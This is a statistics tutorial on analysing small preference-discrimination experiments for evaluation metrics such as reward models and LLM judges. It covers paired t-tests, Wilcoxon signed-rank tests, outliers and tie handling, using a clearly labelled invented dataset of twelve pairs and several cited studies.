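# Statistical reporting for small preference-discrimination experiments: paired t-tests, Wilcoxon tests, Cohen's d and win–loss–tie counts

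## How a preference-discrimination experiment works

A preference-discrimination experiment tests whether an evaluation metric gives better outputs higher scores than worse ones. A metric here is any method that scores the quality of a text. It may be a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human choices between answers. It may also be a rubric score, where a grader (often another language model) checks an answer against a list of criteria and adds up the points, or a text-similarity measure, which compares an answer with a reference text. The experimenter collects pairs of outputs in which people already consider one better, then checks whether the metric gives that one a higher score.

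Developers use such metrics to compare language models, to choose among candidate answers and to supply the reward when they train a model. If a metric cannot rank two answers when the better one is already clear, there is little reason to trust it when nobody knows which is better. Careful labelling costs money, so an experiment may have no more than a few dozen pairs, and a metric can do well on so few pairs by chance. Researchers often don't check for this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

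### The steps

A preference-discrimination experiment uses preference pairs. Each pair has two outputs for the same prompt, one labeled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Human raters can assign the labels after reading both outputs, or the experimenter can construct a pair by damaging a copy of a good answer. Constructed pairs have cleaner labels and allow close control over how much the two outputs differ, but they test the metric only on the kinds of damage the experimenter thought of.

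Next, the experimenter hides the labels from the metric. A text-similarity formula has no input for a label, but a language model acting as judge needs more care because any stray phrase in its instructions can change the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models grade sets of story ingredients on a 7-point scale. They told the judge either that a set was its own selection or that it came from another language model. The same sets scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made them. Those labels described authorship, so they provide only indirect evidence about preference labels, but a judge affected by them would probably also be affected by the word "preferred".

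A judge that sees both outputs at once can also favour one because of its position, so experimenters usually run each pair in both orders. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, avoid this bias by having the judge score each response in a separate session, without showing it the preference label or the competing response.

For each pair, the experimenter then subtracts the metric's score for the rejected output from its score for the preferred one to get the paired difference D. A positive D is a win for the metric, a negative D is a loss, and a D of exactly zero is a tie. Pairs that end in a win or a loss are called decided pairs. If the metric gives slightly different scores each time it runs, as language-model judges tend to, the experimenter can average several runs so that each pair still contributes one difference. All later analysis uses these differences.

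### Twelve invented pairs

The numbers below are made-up scores from a metric that rates outputs from 0 to 100. Every calculation in later sections uses the same twelve pairs.

*Invented data: scores for twelve preference pairs*

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected | D | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 70 | 1 | win |
| 2 | 62 | 64 | −2 | loss |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | 3 | win |
| 4 | 79 | 75 | 4 | win |
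| 5 | 63 | 68 | −5 | loss |
| 6 | 64 | 58 | 6 | win |
| 7 | 52 | 45 | 7 | win |
| 8 | 69 | 61 | 8 | win |
| 9 | 81 | 72 | 9 | win |
| 10 | 66 | 55 | 11 | win |
| 11 | 70 | 30 | 40 | win |
| 12 | 66 | 66 | 0 | tie |

There are nine wins, two losses and one tie. The differences add up to 82, so their mean is 6.8 points.

Pair 11 is an outlier. Its difference of 40 is almost four times the next largest and makes up nearly half of the total. Without it, the mean falls to 3.8. Perhaps the rejected output in that pair was very bad and the metric scored it correctly, or the scoring software cut the text off halfway. Someone has to read the output to find out which.

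Pair 12, the tie, has no direction, and analysts differ on whether to count it as a failure, drop it or give it half credit. Pair 1 has a direction because its scores differ by 1 point, but on a 100-point scale that may mean no more than a difference of 0.

The spread of the differences matters as much as their mean. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the distance of a typical value from the mean. The calculation squares each value's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides the sum by one less than the number of values, and takes the square root. The standard deviation of the twelve differences is 11.5 points. Without pair 11 it is 5.0, so that pair accounts for more than half of the apparent spread.

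### Why the scores stay in pairs

Ignoring the pairing and comparing the average preferred score (66.5) with the average rejected score (59.7) would give the same 6.8-point gap, but the amount of noise around it would differ.

In the invented data, the preferred output of pair 7 scored 52 and the rejected output of pair 1 scored 70. This doesn't count against the metric, because the two outputs answer different prompts and the prompt in pair 7 may be harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with school exams. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. The ten-point difference would be stronger evidence that the second candidate is better if both had sat the same exam.

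The algebra is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets it out for two models that answer the same questions, and it carries over directly to two outputs for the same prompt. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together:

Var(D) = Var(preferred) + Var(rejected) − 2 × Cov(preferred, rejected)

An analysis that ignores the pairs uses only the first two terms. A paired analysis also subtracts the third, the covariance term, which is positive whenever hard prompts lower both scores and easy prompts raise both. In the invented data, the first two terms add up to 235, and subtracting the covariance term of 104 leaves 131.

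For the twelve pairs, pairing reduces the standard error of the mean difference from 4.4 points to 3.3. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that the standard deviation describes how scattered the data are, while the standard error describes how precisely they estimate the mean. Adding more pairs shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same.

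Wang gives comparable figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that each solve about half the problems must typically differ by 11 percentage points to count as reliably different in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 in a paired one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends comparing scores within the same item because this cancels the noise they share. Pairing helps only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across prompts.

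### What "no discrimination" means

A metric has no discrimination if its scores carry no information about which output is the preferred one. Swap the two labels in any pair and nothing about the scores would look out of place. Wins and losses are then equally likely, and the differences scatter evenly around zero. With two outputs per prompt, a metric that picks at random is right half the time, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives 50% as the random baseline for tests of that form. (Its own baseline is mostly 25%, because it sets one correct response among several wrong ones.)

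The 50% win rate expected from a metric that cannot discriminate assumes that there are no ties. A metric that gives every output the same score also cannot discriminate, but it ties on every pair and wins none. So a win rate below 50% can come from a metric that is often wrong or from one that is seldom wrong but usually ties.

The null hypothesis is the assumption of no discrimination, and a significance test measures how badly the data fit it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the resulting p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were true. For example, a metric might win all six pairs in an experiment with no ties. With no discrimination, each pair is a coin toss, so the probability of six wins is 1 in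 64. Six losses would be equally extreme, and counting both outcomes gives a p-value of 2 in 64, or about 0.03.

That p-value of 0.03 is not the probability that the metric is useless, because the calculation assumes from the start that it is. Reading it that way is an extremely common mistake. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) collected 55 studies of how people interpret such statistics, with more than 15,000 participants in total, and found widespread misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

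By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05. A false positive is a significant result from a metric that does not discriminate. The cut-off limits how often false positives occur in the long run, so someone who tests twenty useless metrics at 0.05 should expect about one of them to pass. It does not limit how often a test misses a real effect. Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value does not establish the absence of an effect, since noise in a small study can hide even a large effect.

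A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the example of two groups whose means are 10 and 12 and whose standard deviations are both 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 observations in each group and 0.000001 with 300 in each, though the difference is 2 in both cases. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, gives this sensitivity to sample size as a reason to report an effect size beside the p-value. An effect size measures how big the difference is. It can be in the metric's own points, like the 6.8 above, or standardised, which usually means dividing by a standard deviation so that metrics with different scales can be compared.

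Any estimate from a dozen pairs is rough, and a confidence interval puts a range around it. A 95% interval for the mean difference contains the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. For example, if the interval runs from 2 to 9 points, the data fit a true mean difference of 2 or 9 reasonably well but fit zero poorly. The 95% describes the procedure over many experiments with sound data, where about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An experimenter can't tell whether a particular interval is one of them.

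### Three questions, and a medical case

An analysis of paired differences examines whether preferred and rejected outputs differ by more than chance would produce, how large the difference is, and how consistently it holds across pairs. One very large difference can raise the mean even when most pairs differ little, and a metric can score the preferred output higher in nearly every pair by margins too small to be useful. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) therefore reports both the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which measures size, and the share of pairs in which the accepted report outscores the rejected one, which measures consistency.

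Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, ran an experiment of this type, which they call a test of discriminative sensitivity. They had built a system that uses retrieved medical sources to write a separate grading rubric for each patient question, and they tested whether its rubrics help a judge notice small but dangerous errors. They used reference answers from HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with physician-reviewed answers. The language model GPT-4.1 produced a near-miss copy of each reference answer with exactly one clinically meaningful change, such as dropping a warning sign, altering the urgency of care, removing a contraindication or adding unsupported reassurance.

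GPT-4.1 was also the judge. It was given the two answers labelled A and B, scored them under the rubric, and returned a verdict of A, B or neither. Chen and colleagues ran each pair six times, three with the answers in each order, and recorded the majority verdict as a win, tie or loss for the reference answer. They also averaged the score difference over each pair's runs, and then over all pairs. The loss column here was calculated by subtracting wins and ties from the total.

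| Rubric given to the judge | Win | Tie | Loss | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric from Chen and colleagues' system | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.0% | 8.658 |
| Rubric that GPT-4o wrote in one step | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 4.972 |
| No rubric | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 0.832 |

The win rate with the new rubrics was only 38.2% because the judge rated most pairs as ties, which is understandable when the two answers differ by one detail. It almost never preferred the damaged answer. By contrast, when Liu and Wang had a strong language model score 41,388 pairs from general preference datasets, only about 5% were ties. The medical ties also include pairs with slightly different totals, because the judge is instructed to answer "same" whenever the totals are very close.

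The mean difference needs more caution because rubrics differ in how many points they award. Chen and colleagues' sample rubric, for a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble, has 69 points for good features, while the generic rubric they use as a baseline elsewhere in the paper has 13. Some of the rise from 4.972 to 8.658 could therefore reflect larger point totals rather than better judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are heuristic and that they did not test others. Dividing each mean by the standard deviation of its differences would have removed the effect of a uniformly larger scale.

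The paper reports no p-value or confidence interval for these figures, and it gives the number of conversations (254) but not the number of pairs. If each conversation supplied one pair, 38.2% would be about 97 wins and no losses, and no test would be needed to rule out chance. The narrower gap of 7.8 percentage points between the new rubrics and GPT-4o's does need a test that compares the two rubrics pair by pair.

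## The paired t-test

The paired t-test checks whether the mean difference between paired scores is further from zero than chance alone would usually produce. It uses the original scores only to calculate these differences.

W. S. Gosset, a Guinness brewery employee who published as "Student", introduced the method in 1908 in *The Probable Error of a Mean*. He applied it to ten patients who had each taken two sleeping drugs, subtracting each patient's extra hours of sleep on the first drug from those on the second. Senn and Richardson (1994) recount in *The First t-Test* that in 1934 a reader noticed the columns had the wrong drug names. The test cannot detect this kind of error, including swapped preference labels.

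### From the differences to a p-value

The test statistic t is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

t = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √n)

Here n is the number of pairs. For the twelve invented pairs, the squared deviations of the differences from their mean add up to 1,445.7. The remaining calculation takes four steps.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 82 / 12 | 6.83 |
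| Standard deviation | √(1,445.7 / 11) | 11.46 |
| Standard error | 11.46 / √12 | 3.31 |
| t | 6.83 / 3.31 | 2.06 |

So the mean difference lies 2.06 standard errors above zero. Because t is this ratio, a small mean can produce a large t if the differences are consistent. Shier (2004), in *Statistics*, works through the same steps for twenty students who took a test before and after a course. They gained only 2.05 points on average, but the standard deviation of the gains was 2.8, so t was 3.23 and the p-value was 0.004.

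To turn t into a p-value, the analyst needs to know how t varies when the true mean difference is zero. If the true standard deviation were known, t would follow the normal distribution. But the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from the same twelve differences, and sometimes the estimate is much too small, which makes t too large. Student worked out the distribution that allows for this, now called the t-distribution. It has thicker tails than the normal distribution, so large values of t are more likely. In one of Student's examples, with samples of ten, the normal distribution gives odds of about 7,000 to 1, while the correct odds are about 550 to 1.

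The exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for this test is the number of pairs minus one. The deviations of the twelve differences from their mean add up to zero, so any eleven determine the last. With 11 degrees of freedom, a t of at least 2.06 in either direction has a probability of 0.063 if the true mean difference is zero. This probability is the two-sided p-value, which counts both directions because a metric could also rate the worse outputs higher. Papers usually write the result as t(11) = 2.06, p = 0.063.

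The 95% confidence interval uses the same mean difference and standard error. With 11 degrees of freedom, 95% of the t-distribution lies between −2.201 and 2.201, so the interval is 6.83 ± 2.201 × 3.31, or −0.5 to 14.1 points. It contains zero, as it must when the p-value is above 0.05. Because it also contains 14, which would be a large gap on a 100-point scale, twelve pairs with this much spread can't distinguish a useless metric from a very good one.

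Many papers on language-model evaluation use the normal multiplier, 1.96, instead of the t multiplier, which is 2.201 for twelve pairs. Miller does so for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of questions, where the two multipliers are nearly identical. Wang limits the normal approximation to evaluations with more than about 100 questions. With twelve pairs, using the normal approximation would make the result significant at the 5% level, because the interval would run from 0.3 to 13.3 and the p-value would be 0.039.

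### What pairing gains

Pairing lowers the standard error because the variance of the differences is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is the correlation between the two sets of scores multiplied by both standard deviations. In the invented data, the preferred scores have a variance of 71.5, the rejected scores have a variance of 163.9 and the correlation is 0.48, so the covariance is 52.0. Pairing therefore reduces the variance used in the standard error from 235.4 to 131.4.

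An analyst who ignored the pairs would use 235.4 instead. The mean difference would still be 6.83, but t would fall to 1.54 and the p-value would rise to about 0.14. Matching the paired standard error without pairing would require about 22 preferred and 22 rejected outputs instead of 12 of each.

If the two sets of scores have equal variances, pairing removes a share of the variance equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. But pairing leaves 11 degrees of freedom, where an unpaired test on the same scores would have up to 22, and this raises the multiplier from 2.07 to 2.20. If the scores were uncorrelated, the paired interval would be slightly wider, but scores are rarely uncorrelated when both outputs answer the same prompt. Student saw the benefit of pairing in the sleep data, where the differences varied less than the results for either drug, and thought the likely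 reason was that a given patient responded similarly to both.

In November 2024, Miller recommended paired analysis for comparing two language models on the same evaluation questions. He called the reduction in variance "free" because it requires no new data, and asked authors to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. In his worked example, where that correlation is 0.5, he understates the reduction as one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives one half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

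In a December 2025 paper, Wang measured the noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many evaluations, the paired difference had about the same variance as one model's scores. An unpaired comparison of two similar models has twice that variance, so pairing typically removed about half the variance.

Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty, which both models share, but not the run-to-run randomness in each model's answers. Wang found that this randomness was usually the larger source of variation once the scores were paired. Averaging many answers to each question reduced the smallest detectable gap in a paired comparison on the HumanEval programming problems from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. In a preference experiment with a noisy language-model judge, the experimenter can likewise average repeated scores of the same output.

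In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared how many questions paired and unpaired tests need. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is paired.) For the twelve invented pairs, the ratio is 1.8.

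All these measurements compare two models' answers, mostly marked right or wrong. A preference experiment compares one metric's scores for two outputs, and the correlation could be quite different. The scores will probably be very highly correlated if the rejected output is a copy of the preferred one with a single sentence changed, but the correlation may be weak if the two outputs come from unrelated systems. The experimenter can calculate the correlation from the scores and report it as one extra number.

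### What the test assumes

The p-value and the interval are exact if the pairs are independent and the differences are normally distributed. In practice, the differences only need to be roughly normal.

The paired t-test requires independence only between pairs. Macmillan's *9.2 Calculating the Paired-Samples t Test* gives the example of people measured under two conditions, where each person's two measurements are related but one person's results must not affect another's. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, says that whatever makes one pair's difference too high or too low should affect only that pair. Its counterexample is six pairs of measurements from three animals, two pairs from each. Several preference pairs built from one prompt would break the assumption in the same way.

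The normality assumption applies to the differences, not the scores, as Shier points out. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, so the scores cluster around 80 and 40 and are not normally distributed. If the preferred output scores about 5 points higher in both groups, give or take a few, the differences can still form a single symmetrical cluster, and the test works well.

### How a larger win can weaken the result

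The twelve differences clearly fit a normal curve poorly because of pair 11, whose preferred output scored 70 and rejected output scored 30. If the rejected output had scored 58 instead, the metric would have won that pair by 12 points rather than 40. That change would raise t from 2.06 to 2.95 and lower the p-value from 0.063 to 0.013, even though a smaller win looks like weaker evidence in the metric's favour.

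This happens because the difference in pair 11 affects both the mean in the numerator of t and the standard error in the denominator. When that difference grows from 12 to 40, the mean rises about one and a half times, from 4.5 to 6.8, while the standard error more than doubles, from 1.5 to 3.3. The table shows the results for other values of this difference, with the remaining eleven pairs unchanged.

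*Effect of the difference in pair 11 on the paired t-test*

| Difference in pair 11 | Mean | Standard deviation | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.50 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.95 | 0.013 |
| 25 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 2.50 | 0.029 |
| 40 | 6.8 | 11.5 | 2.06 | 0.063 |
| 70 | 9.3 | 19.7 | 1.64 | 0.129 |

A 25-point win in pair 11 gives almost the same p-value as a tie. If the win is larger than about 34 points, the result is no longer significant at 0.05.

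Derrick, Broad and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design*, used six pairs to show that one extreme difference can make a paired t-test non-significant, even when it points in the same direction as the others. They fixed five differences at 8, 10, 0, 3 and 6 and varied the sixth. The p-value was 0.012 when the sixth difference was 7, and 0.108 when it was 37. They also proved that t approaches 1 as a single positive difference grows without limit, whatever the other differences are. If one difference x is far larger than the rest, the mean is about x/n and the standard deviation about x/√n. Dividing the standard deviation by √n gives a standard error of about x/n, the same as the mean, so t is about 1, which is never significant at the usual cut-off.

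*Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests* (Wisler and Ghosh, 2026) gives a formula for the turning point. When one difference is added to a set of n, t is highest if the new difference is (n − 1)/(n × m) standard deviations above the mean of the existing differences, where m is that mean divided by their standard deviation. For the eleven pairs other than pair 11, m is 0.77, so t is highest when pair 11 has a difference of about 9.7 points. If the difference is more than about 24 points, t is lower than it would be without pair 11.

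The formula also means that the turning point comes sooner when the other pairs agree well. In Student's sleep data, nine of the ten patients slept between 0 and 2.4 hours longer on the second drug, and the other slept 4.6 hours longer. Wisler and Ghosh calculated a t of 5.66 without that patient and 4.06 with them. Both results were significant, but including the patient who benefited most lowered t.

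With few pairs, then, a single huge win is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. Wisler and Ghosh let readers choose the cut-off for an outlier. In their simulations with fewer than 15 values, whenever adding a value more than two standard deviations above the mean of the others made a result significant, a less extreme value would have done so too. With a cut-off of three standard deviations, the same was true below 30 values. But a scoring error that turns a loss into an ordinary 10-point win can still produce a false positive, and the win would not be large enough to stand out.

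A large loss reduces t more because it lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. If the metric had lost pair 11 by 12 points, t would be only 1.32.

None of this justifies editing or dropping pair 11. Leaving it out gives a p-value of 0.029, but that p-value isn't valid if the analyst removed the pair because doing so improved the result. If the software cut off the output, the experimenter should score the full text and repeat the analysis. If the 40-point difference is genuine, the pair should stay in the data unchanged.

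Automatic rules for detecting outliers do not help much with samples this small. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Pair 11 is not flagged, at 2.9, because it inflates the standard deviation. In a sample of twelve, no value can be more than 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other eleven pairs, pair 11 is 7.3 standard deviations from the mean. Derrick and colleagues looked for a suitable detection method for small paired samples and did not find one. The outlier is easy to see in a plot of the differences.

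### Skewed differences

Skew means that the differences stretch further in one direction than in the other. It can make the test unreliable even when no value in the sample looks odd. Suppose a metric wins by about 1 point in 19 pairs out of 20 and loses by 19 points in the remaining one, perhaps because it handles one kind of padding badly. Its true mean difference is zero. But 54% of experiments with twelve pairs will contain none of the large losses, only twelve wins of about 1 point with hardly any spread, so t will be very large and the p-value very small. The test therefore rejects the true mean of zero far more often than 5% of the time.

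This metric picks the preferred output 95% of the time, so it does discriminate. If it did not discriminate at all, the differences would be symmetrical around zero, with no skew. Skew therefore mainly threatens claims about the average margin, including the confidence interval. Derrick and colleagues cite earlier simulations that fit this account. The false-positive rate stayed about right when outliers were spread evenly on both sides, but rose when they were mostly on one side.

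Student expected moderate departures from normality to do little harm. He argued that in a skewed population, samples with unusually large means also tend to have large standard deviations, so the two partly cancel when one is divided by the other. Tavakol and Wilcox (2013), in *Medical education research*, warn, however, that non-normal data can lead to poor control of false positives and low power (a low probability of detecting a real difference). The harm depends on the shape of the differences and the number of pairs. With more pairs, the distribution of the mean difference gets closer to normal, even if the individual differences are not normally distributed. Arawjo prefers methods that do not assume a normal distribution, because scores in language-model evaluations rarely have one.

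*The bread and butter of statistical analysis “t-test”* gives a rule of thumb for when to avoid the test: with fewer than 15 observations, if the data are clearly skewed or contain outliers, and with 15 or more, if there are severe outliers. By that rule, the twelve pairs do not qualify for the test. But a sample this small may look normal even when the population is not. As Student wrote, a small sample gives "no real information" about how a population departs from normality. In the example of the rare large losses, the most misleading samples are the ones with no visible outlier.

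## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces each paired difference with its rank and compares the ranks of the wins with those of the losses. Pair 11 has the largest difference in the invented data, so it gets the top rank. It would get the same rank with a difference of 12 points or 400, so it can't dominate the result as it does in the paired t-test.

The chemist Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*. The paper also contains the rank-sum test, which is for two unpaired groups and is easy to run by mistake. In the statistics language R, one command runs both tests. According to the R Project's manual page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, a user who supplies two columns of scores gets the rank-sum test unless they add the setting for paired data.

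### Ranks and sign patterns

The analyst first drops the ties, which leaves eleven decided pairs in the invented data, and then ranks the differences by absolute value (their size without the sign), starting with 1 for the smallest. The invented pairs are already in order of size, so each decided pair's rank is the same as its number. The losses are pairs 2 and 5, with a rank sum of 7. The wins have the other nine ranks, which add up to 59. (The gap between the two sums divided by their total is the rank-biserial correlation, an effect size.)

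To get a p-value, the analyst compares these sums with what chance would produce. If the metric does not discriminate, each of the eleven differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the same eleven ranks have 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. The losses have a rank sum of 7 or less in 19 of these patterns.

*Sign patterns with a losing rank sum of 7 or less*

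| Losses in the pattern | Ranks of the losses | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 |
| One | Any rank from 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Two | 1 with 2 to 6; 2 with 3 to 5; 3 with 4 | 9 |
| Three | 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4 | 2 |

Another 19 patterns are equally lopsided in favour of the rejected outputs, so the exact two-sided p-value is 38/2,048, or 0.019. The paired t-test gave 0.063, which depended heavily on the size of the win in pair 11. The Wilcoxon p-value stays at 0.019 as long as that win is more than 11 points.

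The tutorial *Rank based tests* lists all 32 possible patterns of positive and negative signs for a sample of five. The sample's only negative value has rank 2. Six of the 32 patterns are at least that extreme in either direction, so the p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19.

Ranking ignores how much larger one difference is than another, but it still requires the differences to be comparable across pairs. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, calls this a qualitative assumption, meaning that larger differences count for more but their exact sizes do not matter. The assumption can fail if each prompt has its own rubric, as in the medical experiment by Chen and colleagues. A 6-point gap under a long rubric may mean less than a 3-point gap under a short one, but it gets the higher rank. Converting each score to a percentage of its rubric's total before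 subtracting would remove the most obvious part of the problem.

### The smallest possible p-value

A metric's strongest possible result is to win every decided pair. Of the 2ⁿ possible win–loss patterns for n decided pairs, one is all wins and one is all losses, so the two-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 2/2ⁿ.

*Limits of the exact test, by number of decided pairs*

| Decided pairs | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p | Largest losing rank sum with p ≤ 0.05 |
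|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 8 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.0005 | 13 |

With five decided pairs, the p-value cannot reach 0.05, however large the wins are. With six, the metric has to win them all, because even one loss with the smallest difference raises the p-value to 4/64, or 0.0625. With eleven, the result can still be significant with a few small losses or one of moderate size, but a single loss with the largest difference has a rank sum of 11, which is just too large for significance.

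The limit depends on the number of decided pairs, so an experiment with many ties can hit it unexpectedly. In the medical experiment, about 62% of pairs tied under the new rubrics. At that rate, twelve pairs would leave only four or five decided ones, too few for a significant result.

### Exact and approximate p-values

Counting patterns by hand soon becomes impractical, since thirty decided pairs have more than a billion. Computers use shortcuts that avoid listing them all, but many programs switch to a normal approximation for larger samples. If the metric does not discriminate, the rank sum of the wins has these properties:

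mean = n(n + 1)/4

standard deviation = √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

For eleven decided pairs, the mean is 33 and the standard deviation is 11.2. The observed sum of 59 is 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.021. Without tied ranks, the rank sum takes only whole-number values, whereas the normal curve is continuous, so some programs first move the sum half a point towards the mean. This continuity correction raises the p-value to 0.023. The exact p-value is 0.019.

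The approximation can be very close even with few pairs. Wilcoxon's example has fifteen pairs of corn plants, with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant in each. For these data, the Python library SciPy gives an exact p-value of 0.0413 and an approximate one of 0.0409.

With fewer decided pairs, the approximation can produce a p-value lower than any the exact test can give. For five wins and no losses, it gives 0.043 without the continuity correction, but the exact test's minimum is 0.0625. If the data include ties or tied ranks, SciPy goes through all the sign patterns only when there are at most 13 pairs, counting the ties. With more pairs, it uses the normal approximation, without the continuity correction unless the user asks for it. An experiment with five wins and nine ties has 14 pairs, so SciPy's default settings would report 0.043, which looks significant.

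R calculates exact p-values by default for fewer than 50 pairs. Until 2026 it used the corrected normal approximation for data with ties or tied ranks, so older versions give 0.023 for the invented data. Version 4.6.0, from April 2026, calculates exact values in those cases too. SciPy also used to switch to a normal approximation whenever there was a tie, which would give 0.021. The same twelve differences can produce p-values of 0.019, 0.021 or 0.023 depending on the software version. The discrepancy is harmless here but would matter for a result near the cut-off.

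### Ties and tied ranks

In software manuals, "zeros" usually means pairs with no difference, and "ties" means differences of equal size, which are called tied ranks here. Each of the equal differences gets the average of the ranks they would have taken up. For example, if the rejected output in pair 3 had scored 53 instead of 52, the win would be 2 points, the same size as the loss in pair 2, and both would have rank 2.5. The losing rank sum would rise from 7 to 7.5. Of the 2,048 patterns, 21 would be at least that extreme in each direction, so the two-sided p-value would be 42/2,048, or 0.021.

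Rounding errors can hide ties. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so two differences that should both be 0.05 may differ in the seventeenth decimal place and get separate ranks. In a four-pair example in SciPy's manual, this changes a one-sided p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. The manual recommends calculating and rounding the differences before running the test. In May 2026, the R Project (2026) changed the development version of R so that it treats almost equal differences as equal and almost-zero differences as zero.

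Ties are harder to deal with, and there are three common methods. Wilcoxon recommended dropping them. In 1959 the statistician John Pratt proposed ranking them with the other differences, as the smallest, and then discarding their ranks. The third method keeps the ranks of the ties and splits their sum equally between the wins and the losses.

Dropping ties and using Pratt's method can give quite different results. Suppose an experiment has four ties, losses of 1 and 2 points, and wins of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. If the analyst drops the ties, the losses have ranks 1 and 2, which sum to 3. Five of the 128 possible sign patterns give the losses a rank sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 10/128, or 0.078.

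Under Pratt's method, the ties take ranks 1 to 4. The losses have ranks 5 and 6, which sum to 11, and the wins have ranks 7 to 11. Nine patterns have a losing sum of 11 or less: the one with no losses, the seven with a single loss, and the observed one. The p-value is 18/128, or 0.141. It is higher because a single loss of 7 points now counts as no worse than two losses of 1 and 2 points. When the ties are dropped, that single loss has rank 7 and counts as clearly worse.

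*Exact two-sided p-values under two treatments of ties*

| Differences | Ties dropped | Pratt's method |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve invented pairs | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Four ties, losses of 1 and 2, wins of 3 to 7 | 0.078 | 0.141 |
| The same with an added win of 8 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Two ties, losses of 2, 3 and 5, six wins of 6 to 16 | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| One tie, eleven wins of 2 to 17, a loss of 18 | 0.034 | 0.024 |

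In the invented data, the two methods agree by coincidence. Pratt's method removes one pattern from the count (losses with original ranks 1, 2 and 4) and adds another (a single loss with original rank 8), so the total remains 19.

The data with two ties come from Pratt's paper. In the R-help thread *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test*, a user ran the data through three R commands, got different p-values and asked which was correct. The exact p-values of 0.055 and 0.090 are both correct, but they treat the ties differently.

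The last row is also Pratt's example, which he used to argue against dropping ties. With the tie dropped, the p-value is 0.034. If the tie becomes a loss of 1 point, the p-value falls to 0.027, so the evidence for the metric looks stronger after a slightly worse result. Pratt's method gives 0.024 with the tie and 0.027 with the loss, so the evidence weakens as it should. The row also shows that Pratt's method can give a smaller p-value than dropping ties, although SciPy's manual describes it as "more conservative".

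A method that avoids this paradox can still miss more real effects than one that doesn't. Conover (1973), in *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test*, compared the two methods by their large-sample efficiency, which measures how many observations each needs to detect the same small effect. Pratt's method did better in an example where all differences were equally common, while dropping zeros did better in one where the differences followed a binomial distribution, with small differences more common than large ones.

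Whether it is better to use Pratt's method or drop the ties depends on how common each size of difference is, and a dozen pairs give little information about that. Suppose all differences are whole numbers from −2 to 2, and a 2-point difference is twice as strong a sign of the metric's direction as a 1-point difference, so that its rank would ideally be twice as high. If all five values are equally common, its average rank in a large sample is exactly twice as high under Pratt's method, but three times as high when the ties are dropped. If the values instead occur in the proportions 1 : 4 : 6 : 4 : 1, the ratio is 1.5 under Pratt's method and 2.25 when the ties are dropped, so dropping them comes closer to the ideal ratio of 2.

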